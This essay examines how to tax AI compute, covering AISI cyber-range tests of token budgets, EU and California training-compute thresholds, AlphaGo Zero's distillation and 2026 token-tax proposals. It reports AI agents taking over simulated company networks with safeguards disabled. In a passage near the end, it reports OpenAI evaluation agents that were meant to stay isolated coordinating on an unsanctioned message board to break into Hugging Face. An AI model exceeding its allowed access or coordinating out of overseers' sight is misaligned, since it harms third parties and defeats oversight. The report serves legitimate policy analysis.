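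This matters for a tax because the danger added per token differs between models. The same 47.5 million extra tokens add 3 hours and 20 minutes to the older model's horizon and 12 hours to the newer model's, 3.6 times as much. If harm grew in proportion to the horizon, which nobody has shown, the right tax on those tokens would be 3.6 times as high for the newer model. So a corrective tax on use would need different rates for different models, and setting them would require testing the models.

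The same reasoning applies to training, because a more capable model is more dangerous when people can afford to run it for a long time. A tax that slowed the arrival of better models would also limit what attackers could do with large token budgets. But AISI compared newer models with older ones, rather than models trained with different amounts of compute. Some of the difference between generations comes from better data and methods, which a tax on training FLOP would not cover.

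The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller. A regulator who set tax rates using tests with small token budgets would underestimate both the danger of the newest models and how quickly the rates would go out of date.

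The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the others. The task collection AISI described in the spring of 2026 had only six tasks that would take an expert 8 hours or more, and the longest would take 12. AISI said then that without the 2.5-million-token cap, the best models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. Its later method does produce an estimate, but that estimate is longer than any of those tasks. Newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

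AISI also compared how long a task takes a human with the fewest tokens any model had used to complete it, across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research group that tests AI models. The number of tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the human time, or somewhat more slowly. This is encouraging for a tax on use, since a bigger attack would normally incur more tax. But the tax would also fall on defenders, because companies use the same models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, and a token count doesn't separate the two uses.

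### Breaking into a whole network

Most of these tasks test one skill at a time. AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model must complete a long series of steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so testers who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't do it.

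Extra tokens eventually stopped helping some models. McFadyen and colleagues compared five models on The Last Ones with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped making progress well before the end, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. Three others were still improving when they reached the token limit. The newest, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off only after completing most of the steps, and AISI reports that it finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The network was small and undefended, and the models started with access to it.

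AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route planted by its designers for a model to find. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had taken control of the simulated company's research systems without human help.

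*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) puts the median GPT-6.2 Astra run at 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours and $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

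The test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards. The network had automatic protection software, but no security staff or AI defenders responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it didn't work properly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve on these results.

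AISI says the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more reserved, concluding that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The gaps in Zero Energy's defences may explain some of the difference.

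An attacker using the public version would also have to get past its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help. Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These safeguards offer no protection if someone steals a copy of the model and removes them.

The median cost of a successful attack run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A 10% tax would add about $17 to the cost with the newer model, and raising it to $429 again would take a tax of about 155%.

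## The EU AI Act and California's SB 53: rules keyed to training compute

AISI's tests showed that a model can be far more dangerous with a large token budget than with a small one. The main laws on advanced AI, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, select models for oversight mainly by training compute, without regard to token budget. Neither is a tax, but their drafters had to decide what counts as training compute, and the results show how it works in practice as a proxy for risk.

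### What the EU counts

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Systemic risk means large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security, that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models. The developer must evaluate such a model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

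Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can contest the presumption by submitting benchmark results to show that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. It cannot rely on having good safeguards, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the leading models.

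The guidelines also set out which computing to include. As a general rule, developers should count everything that contributes to the model's capabilities:

| Developers count | Developers may leave out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and later training | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples they discard | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
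| Training earlier models whose parameters they build into the new one | Training a larger model whose outputs the new one learns to imitate (distillation) |
| | Training separate models that score answers during training |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

If a model writes 100 solutions and the developer trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts.

The list doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name, but all the compute it uses probably counts, because it changes the model's parameters and the attempts the model generates resemble private synthetic data. A developer who left out the attempts would report much less compute, since generating them took 87% of the time in a typical reinforcement learning step for CantoneseLLM v2.

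Further training by the original developer adds to the model's total, even after release. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that company could add almost 10²⁵ FLOP, the systemic-risk threshold, without taking on those duties. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently exceed the one-third threshold.

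Developers can calculate training compute from the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and what share of their capacity was used, or estimate it at 6 FLOP per parameter per training token. The estimate should be accurate to within 30% and made before the main training run starts. Developers who expect to exceed the threshold should notify the Commission within two weeks. A regulator could not learn a model's lifetime inference compute that early.

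The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the AI Act without changing the threshold. It also kept the Commission's power to adjust the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted an update but that the Commission hadn't committed to one. Tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months, which is a reason to raise it, although inference scaling is a reason to lower it.

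### California's revenue condition

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total explicitly includes reinforcement learning, which the EU guidelines don't name, along with fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. The heaviest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

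The revenue condition spares small companies the paperwork, but a company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A startup with billions of dollars from investors but no product could train a model above the compute threshold and avoid the heaviest duties. SB 53 is also less flexible than the AI Act because, as Ord notes, regulators could switch to thresholds based on capability under the EU law but not under California's.

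### Ten thousand times more inference

In Ord's example, 10,000 times more inference compute lets a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP match one trained with 10²⁷. The smaller model would fall below both legal thresholds.

Ord offers a rule of thumb for such comparisons:

log₁₀ *E* = log₁₀ *T* + 0.7 × log₁₀ *I*.

Here *T* is the training compute, *I* is the multiple of the usual inference compute, and *E* is the training compute that would give the same performance with the usual inference compute. In the example, the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so *E* is about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to 10²⁷.

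The 0.7 is uncertain. The research Ord relies on suggests anything from 0.5 to 1, which puts the example anywhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸. The same formula shows how much extra inference a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would need to reach each level:

| Performance to match | Coefficient 0.5 | Coefficient 0.7 | Coefficient 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | 100 times | 27 times | 10 times |
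| 10²⁶ FLOP (California threshold) | 10,000 times | 720 times | 100 times |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Ord's example) | 1,000,000 times | 19,000 times | 1,000 times |

The top row is believable because the 14-fold difference in tokens between these two levels of training in Ruiloba Portilla's data is within the range. The other rows require the model to keep improving well past the point where gains usually level off, which may be possible only on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

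Ord cites o3 as evidence that developers are raising the limit, because it used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. But this compares two different models, so it doesn't show one model improving across that whole range. ARC Prize's comparison of o3 at different compute levels covered only a 170-fold increase.

Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap* that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and that R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This is good evidence that the threshold can miss a capable model. It is weaker evidence for Ord's exchange rate, because o1 also reasoned at length and OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute. DeepSeek may have trained R1 more efficiently.

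The computing needed to answer questions is the other possible obstacle. A model the size of Olmo 3 needs 64 billion FLOP per token. If an ordinary answer is 1,000 tokens long, using 10,000 times as many takes 10 million tokens, or 6.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per answer. About 1.6 billion such answers would use as much computing as a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. A service that answers 100 million questions a day would reach that total in 16 days, so a company with a mass market would do better to train the larger model.

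Generating only 100 answers would take 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single A100 chip running at its rated speed could do in less than two and a half days. Real systems run well below the rated speed, but a serious attacker could still easily afford it. Cost therefore discourages people from substituting a small model for a large one at scale, but not for a few dangerous uses. For those, the only protection is that extra inference eventually stops helping, and on hacking tasks that probably happens only after a lot of it.

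### What a threshold is for

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds by arguing that they only select models for closer scrutiny. A threshold therefore doesn't have to measure danger accurately, provided the most dangerous models are above it.

Ord has moved some way towards this position. In the February 2025 version of the argument, Ord warned that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach". In the October version, Ord wrote that it complicates the use of thresholds but doesn't necessarily mean that governments should abandon them. Models with a lot of training compute can use extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the thresholds. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from a large token budget supports this, although AISI compared generations of models rather than amounts of training.

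A new dangerous ability should therefore usually appear first in a model whose developer has to test for it. Smaller models may acquire it later, once people run them for long enough or developers train them better. The threshold can give governments early warning, but it can't stop others from getting the ability.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the opposing case in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds in their current form will probably fail to reduce risk. Developers can improve a model after training with techniques that add little or nothing to its training compute, including chain-of-thought reasoning. Hooker's argument has held up well since OpenAI released o1, two months after the paper.

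The disagreement is largely about which models cause the harm. Watching the largest training runs makes sense if the main danger comes from abilities that nobody has seen before. But if it comes from many people using abilities that are already widespread, a model like R1 matters as much as the leading model, and the threshold misses it. Heim and Koessler seem right about early warning. But a tax is supposed to reflect the risk of every model it covers, so Hooker's criticism is a stronger objection to a tax than to a filter.

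### Proposed repairs

The least disruptive fix is to keep the training-compute threshold and test the models that cross it with large inference budgets. Ord notes that the EU's Code of Practice, which contains detailed commitments that developers can adopt to show they comply with the AI Act, already requires them to account for inference compute. Caparelli Piochi also proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget customers can choose for a single call to the model, and run dangerous-capability tests at that budget.

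This would make the tests more realistic, but it wouldn't cover models below the threshold. A limit per call is also a poor guide to how much compute an agent uses when it makes hundreds of calls on one job, as Caparelli Piochi recognises. If a developer publishes the model's parameters, users can set whatever budget they like.

Ord also suggests a lower threshold for reasoning models. Regulators would cover any model above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, and any model above perhaps 10²⁴ that its developer had trained to use long inference. The lower threshold would cover R1 and the reasoning version of Olmo 3, which comes from a non-profit institute that spent about $2.75 million on the whole project. Reasoning is now standard among leading models, so the lower threshold would become the main one in practice, and many more small developers would have to comply.

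Regulators could instead test capabilities directly. The Commission has a legal route to do this because it can designate models below the compute threshold, and its research service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), has published outside experts' proposals for identifying high-impact capabilities. Such tests are closer to what regulators care about, but they can't start until a model exists, and someone has to decide which of the many thousands of models to test and how many tokens each can use in a test.

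Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) makes a more radical proposal: regulate companies rather than models, with triggers such as spending on AI research and development. A company above the trigger would have to manage the risks of everything it does, including running unreleased models with huge inference budgets. This fits inference scaling better than any threshold for individual models. Its weakness is that it doesn't cover a small company or outside user who obtains a capable model and runs it for a long time, which is the case that worried Ord.

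### From a threshold to a price per FLOP

A tax on training FLOP could reuse many of these rules, since the EU already defines training compute, provides two methods of calculating it and requires developers to report it. But a tax would need more accurate reports. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, so a 20% error makes no difference to a developer whose model used 10²⁷, whereas under a tax it would change the amount owed. A developer that used 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP could report 10²⁶, stay within the EU's 30% margin and pay 23% less tax.

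The exclusions would also matter more. If a government copied the EU's list, developers could cut their tax by making synthetic data public or by describing part of their training as exploratory research. Distillation would be less of a problem, because a tax on all training would cover both the large model and the smaller one trained to imitate it. Under the threshold rules, a developer can keep the large model in-house and sell the smaller one without counting the large model's training towards it.

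Such a tax would also make each additional FLOP of training slightly more expensive, whatever the size of the training run. A threshold, by contrast, gives developers a strong reason to stay just below it but no reason to economise once they are far above it. How far the tax would push developers towards inference depends on its rate.

Suppose performance follows Ord's rule of thumb, and a developer wants to reach a given level of performance at the lowest total cost of training the model and running it for a fixed number of answers. A tax at rate *t* on training then multiplies the amount of training the developer chooses by (1 + *t*)^(−0.41) and the amount of inference by (1 + *t*)^0.59. With no loss of capability, a 10% tax would lead to about 4% less training and 6% more inference, and a 100% tax would lead to about 25% less training and 50% more inference.

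If the developer has a fixed budget instead, the same formula implies that a 10% tax makes the developer buy 9% less training compute and leaves inference unchanged. The model is then slightly weaker. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that pace, developers would make up the difference in about three weeks. Doubling the price of training compute would set them back about five months. A modest tax would therefore neither cause the extreme substitution in Ord's example nor do much to slow dangerous capabilities.

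The best argument for taxing training is that the tax can apply before anyone uses the model, even if the developer never sells it. A tax on customers' tokens can't do that. The AI Act has a similar gap. Ord notes that its threshold requires oversight only when a developer places the model on the EU market. A developer could use inference to train stronger and stronger models internally without outsiders knowing. To close that gap, a government would have to charge the tax where the chips are, which would give developers a reason to train in another country.

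The best argument against a flat tax on training compute is that a FLOP has no fixed relationship to harm. In the European Commission's examples, models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to forecast the weather or play chess fall outside the rules for general-purpose models because they can do little else. A flat tax would cover them too. Going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP also takes 100 times as many operations as going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, so the tax on that step would be 100 times as high, though nobody knows whether the step adds 100 times as much danger.

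Lawmakers could reduce some of these problems by exempting the first 10²⁵ FLOP of each model's training. Developers of weather models and most small developers would pay nothing, and a developer that slightly exceeded the threshold would pay tax only on the excess. But the model in Ord's example would also be exempt, however long people ran it.

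## AlphaGo Zero and its successors: inference used to train the next model

A tax on customers' use may not cover most of the risk from AI, even though the o1 charts and AISI's hacking tests might suggest that the risk has moved from training to deployment. Developers also run models on a huge scale to produce training material for the next model, which may then be able to do without the extra inference. The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go.

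### How AlphaGo Zero improved

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built in 2017. Given a Go position, its neural network outputs a value, which predicts who will win, and a probability for every possible move. The network started with random parameters, and the program used no human games. It improved by repeating a cycle of search and imitation.

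Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the program hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to its running averages for the moves that led there. At each step of a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*S* / (1 + *N*).

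Here *Q* is the average value found after the move, *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of simulations that have tried it, *S* is the number that have tried any move from that position, and *c* is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the network gives a high probability but the program has rarely tried, so the search explores those first and later favors the moves with the highest *Q*.

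Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The first simulations mostly try A. If they find a strong reply by the opponent, A's average falls and later simulations switch to B. If 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations go through B, the search gives B a probability of 75%. Moves chosen this way are usually much stronger than the network's first guesses.

The program plays whole games against itself like this, and the network then trains on the record. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce

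(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*,

where *z* is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, *v* is the network's prediction of *z*, *π* is the search's probability for each move, and *p* is the network's. (A further term keeps the parameters from growing too large.) The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting the winner, and the second as its move probabilities approach those of the search. The next time a similar position comes up, the network favours B immediately.

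The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which start from better guesses and find better moves for the network to imitate. Each round consisted of 25,000 games, and a new version replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of their test games. The longest run lasted 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds. Ord, following the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, calls the search step amplification and the imitation step distillation. The whole cycle is known as iterated distillation and amplification.

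### Playing without search

After the 40-day run, DeepMind compared AlphaGo Zero with its earlier Go programs. It also tested the network alone, having it play whichever move it rated most probable. In the rating system DeepMind used, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Player | Computing used to choose a move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5 seconds on 4 chips | 5,185 |
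| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | 5 seconds on 48 chips | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 5 seconds on 176 chips | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | one look at the board | 3,055 |

Even after training on the results of search, AlphaGo Zero played far better with search than without it. Search added 2,130 Elo points, so the network alone would almost never beat the full program.

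But the network alone came within 89 points of AlphaGo Fan, which implies that it would win about 37% of their games. In 2015 DeepMind needed 176 chips searching for five seconds a move to play at that level. Two years later, a network that had started from random moves could almost match it without looking ahead. Ord puts the network alone at roughly the strength of a human professional. Some of the improvement came from a better network design, which Silver and colleagues found to be worth about 1,200 points in play with search. But the training material came from the program's own searches, so much of the network's skill came from inference.

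If an average game lasted 200 moves, AlphaGo Zero ran its network about 9 trillion times to produce the 29 million games. Training used about 6.3 billion positions, counting repeats. Even if training on a position takes three times as much computing as evaluating it, generating the games took roughly 500 times as much computing as learning from them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar imbalance for the successor, AlphaZero, which used 5,000 chips to generate games and 64 chips of a newer type to train the network.

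A tax on customers' use would have collected nothing during those 40 days. Afterwards, someone who used the network without search would have owed tax on only one evaluation per move.

### The same cycle in language models

Reinforcement learning for language models works similarly, usually with repeated attempts instead of a search. If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, training that rewards the successes might raise the rate to 20%. A customer who needed 50 attempts on average would then need five.

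Developers can also use inference to produce synthetic data for pre-training. Ord describes having a reasoning model write large numbers of proofs and programs, checking them, and adding the best to the next model's training text. Essays can't be checked this way, so the model could edit each one several times and the developer could keep those that score best for originality and lack of errors. A reasoning model could also grade human writing so the developer can discard the worst. If this works, some of the gains that appear in pre-training will have come from inference.

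A third method is to distil long reasoning into short answers. Suppose a model uses 9,900 tokens of reasoning and 100 tokens for the final answer on each question. The developer generates 10 billion tokens by having it answer a million questions, then trains a new model to give the final answers directly. If the new model is equally accurate, customers use 9,900 fewer tokens per question, and after about a million questions they have saved as many tokens as the developer generated. For a model the size of Olmo 3, generating the million answers would take about 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the main phase of pre-training.

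The amount owed on each of those answers under a per-token tax would fall by 99%, although the model would be just as capable. The tax would also give developers another reason to distil, and distilling would remove reasoning that people could have read.

Ord suggests that developers might repeat this many times, as DeepMind did with Go, and that this could produce a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems rapidly increase their own abilities. Ord warns that it may not work. The gains could level off after a few rounds, each round could take too long, or every new model might need many more parameters to absorb what the last one worked out. Go is also an unusually favourable case because every game ends with a clear winner. Mathematics and programming come closest to having such a clear test of success, so the method may produce very strong abilities there and much weaker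 ones elsewhere.

### Training or inference?

Few figures are available for how much of a language model's training consists of inference. In a typical reinforcement learning step for CantoneseLLM v2, generating attempts took 87% of the time but probably a much smaller share of the FLOP. Generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so if the developers trained once on every attempt, generation accounted for a quarter of the FLOP. Generation is slow because a model has to produce its tokens one after another, which leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. It would therefore probably account for a much larger share of a tax on chip-hours than of a tax on FLOP.

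Estimates for the largest models are little more than guesswork. One commenter in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum discussion, thinks that reinforcement learning took nearly as much compute as pre-training for xAI's Grok 4, and possibly for GPT-5. On the same assumption about attempts, generation would be about an eighth of all training FLOP. This estimate excludes synthetic data and the experiments before the final training run.

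Even an inspector who could see every operation on every chip would have trouble telling whether this work counts as training. Suppose a developer has a model write a million programs, uses them to measure the model's accuracy, and then trains a new model on the best 10,000. Writing the programs looks like testing until the developer trains on them. The EU's guidelines exclude computing used for testing but count computing used to generate private synthetic data, so the right label depends on what the developer does later. A conversation with a customer can also become training data months after the customer has paid for it.

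Invoices identify customer use, so a tax on sales of tokens would be relatively easy to collect. But if the government taxed those sales and not training, developers would have a reason to sell the same work as training. A chemical company that wants a model to find a better catalyst could pay the developer to run reinforcement learning on that problem and then take the best attempts. The developer could call this a training service. A single rate on all computing would remove the advantage of relabelling, but it would prevent the government from charging more for tokens that add more danger.

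Some inference is neither training nor customer use, and it can still do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. The evaluation had launched tens of thousands of agents, according to a passage from the investigation that Willison quotes. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used the board, and 700 of them took part in the attack. No customer had bought the tokens the agents used, so a tax on customer use would have missed them, as would a tax on training that followed the EU's exclusions. Taxing evaluations has a drawback, though,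 because governments want developers to do more safety testing.

### Pre-training in 2026

Until recently it seemed plausible that pre-training had stopped producing gains, in which case a government could at least ignore that part of the process. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pre-training scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pre-training score but capability scores of 127 and 149.

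The data for these comparisons come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. OpenAI therefore measured how well its models, before any reinforcement learning, predict text they haven't seen. The measure, log-perplexity (also called pre-training loss), is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower value means better prediction.

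overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, going from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 40% to 47%. OpenAI also says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower the measure, so customers' use of longer reasoning can't explain the improvement.

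OpenAI published results for 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results, without using OpenAI's internal model, and put the break between the lines in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate and takes about one at the later rate.

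The improvement is probably real, but the slope of the second line is a poor basis for a forecast because the line covers less than a year of one company's models. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of unseen text, and that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which may affect comparisons with the oldest models.

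Another criticism is that the test text comes from OpenAI's own code, and recent models train more heavily on code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of other developers' models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text. The three sets of results agreed closely, which is somewhat reassuring.

The forum user gw (2026) also offers a less dramatic explanation for the jump in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved its problems and applied its accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. If so, the acceleration was a period of catching up and can't continue at the same rate. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time, so pre-training gains are not unique to OpenAI.

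General capability indexes don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a possible explanation from METR, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This hypothesis would fit AISI's finding that newer models gain more from a large token budget. If it is right, better pre-training might show up mainly when people run the model for a long time.

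Ivanov's main result roughly estimates how much progress comes from outside pre-training. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with published parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its pre-training loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best models of this kind improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace remained with pre-training loss held constant. The uncertainty range is 35% to 75%, and the ratio may be different for the leading companies' private models.

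Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this loss. Ivanov's estimate implies that a cap on it would at most halve the rate of progress. Lorica reports Anthropic's objection that such a cap would also encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning. A tax on pre-training alone would have the same weakness and, like any tax on FLOP, would miss gains from better data and methods.

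### How far "migration" is the right word

The word fits OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025 reasonably well, because pre-training hardly improved and much of what the new models could do depended on long reasoning. Still, it is hard to say how much of the change came from deployment. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that greater inference compute, heavier reinforcement learning and reasoning tokens all arrived within the same few months. The same overlap complicates Ord's comparison of two Claude models.

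Customers' use of AI has become a larger source of risk by late 2026, but training has not become a smaller one, so "migration" is a misleading description. Pre-training is improving again, and developers can turn some of what a model achieves with long inference into abilities that the next model has from the start. A tax on customers' tokens would affect a developer's internal work only indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for it.

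## The token tax proposals of 2026: taxing use instead of training

Most token taxes proposed by American politicians and business leaders would fall on sales to customers, so they would miss the computing that developers do for themselves. Supporters usually want to raise money for the government or for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists a token tax and a tax on AI revenue among the options, and argues that taxes can also discourage layoffs and check the power of large companies. A tax that meets these goals may still do little to prevent a catastrophe.

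### What the proposals would charge

The best-known idea came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who suggested in May 2025 that AI companies pay the government about 3% of their revenue from the use of their models, for redistribution. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) calls this a "token tax", though collecting it would not require counting tokens. On Anthropic's revenue in the first six months of 2026, the tax would come to about $490 million. Amodei has since written in less specific terms about taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*.

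Digital Today reports that the investor Mark Cuban proposed in May 2026 to tax commercial AI providers less than 50 cents per million tokens, with no tax on open-source models or models that people run on their own devices. Cuban wants the tax to push companies to use less electricity, and expects it to raise about $10 billion a year at first. Raising that much would require at least 20 quadrillion taxed tokens a year.

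In August, Representative Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which would tax large AI companies and spend the proceeds on creating jobs. Each company would owe 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI, whichever is higher. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that these rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less and rise as unemployment goes above that level. In an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, Casar explained that the revenue measure stops companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

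A company's revenue from tokens should usually be close to their value, so the 3% would normally apply. The token measure would take over only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the revenue, for instance because the company gave many away. The token measure could also matter for internal use, depending on the wording. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a tax on the tokens that companies sell, while PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, refers to tokens processed. A tax on all tokens processed might cover a company's own research and testing.

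Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) give a more detailed design in *Position*. The AI company would pay the government a percentage of each customer's token bill, 10% in their example. The tax would cover only final consumption, so it would not apply to a chatbot that one business sells to another. It would also exempt AI companies below some level of revenue.

An AI company could underreport its tokens, so Irwin and colleagues want the company that rents out the chips to check. The rental company would first try to verify the count without access to the model's internals. If that failed, it would charge a "norm" rate, based on the average number of tokens that models of that kind use per run. As a last resort, the AI company would have to show outside auditors how the model generated its text. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods are unsolved research problems, so collecting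 the tax today would require the third.

The idea of exempting businesses comes from Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*. They classify a tax on computing power or hardware as a tax on capital, which discourages investment. A token tax on consumers works like a sales tax and doesn't discourage investment. They therefore prefer the token tax while AI is replacing workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Compute taxes would become important if AI systems began to absorb most resources. In a footnote, they set aside taxes meant to reduce existential risk and other harms from AI development.

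### How they would work as taxes on risk

Details that make sense for raising revenue or protecting jobs often make little sense for reducing risk. The rates in the House bill depend on unemployment, which could easily be low in a year when AI systems are dangerous. The rates are also small. Gordon and Patel point out that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. A levy of 2% or 3% is clearly the second kind of tax.

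The business exemption is a bigger problem. Companies probably buy most of the long agent runs that concern AISI, and a criminal can register a company to claim the exemption. A firm that ran a thousand agents all night might not pay the tax that a student would pay on a chatbot subscription. Korinek and Lockwood want to avoid taxing the inputs businesses use in production, but a corrective tax has to fall on those inputs when production causes the harm.

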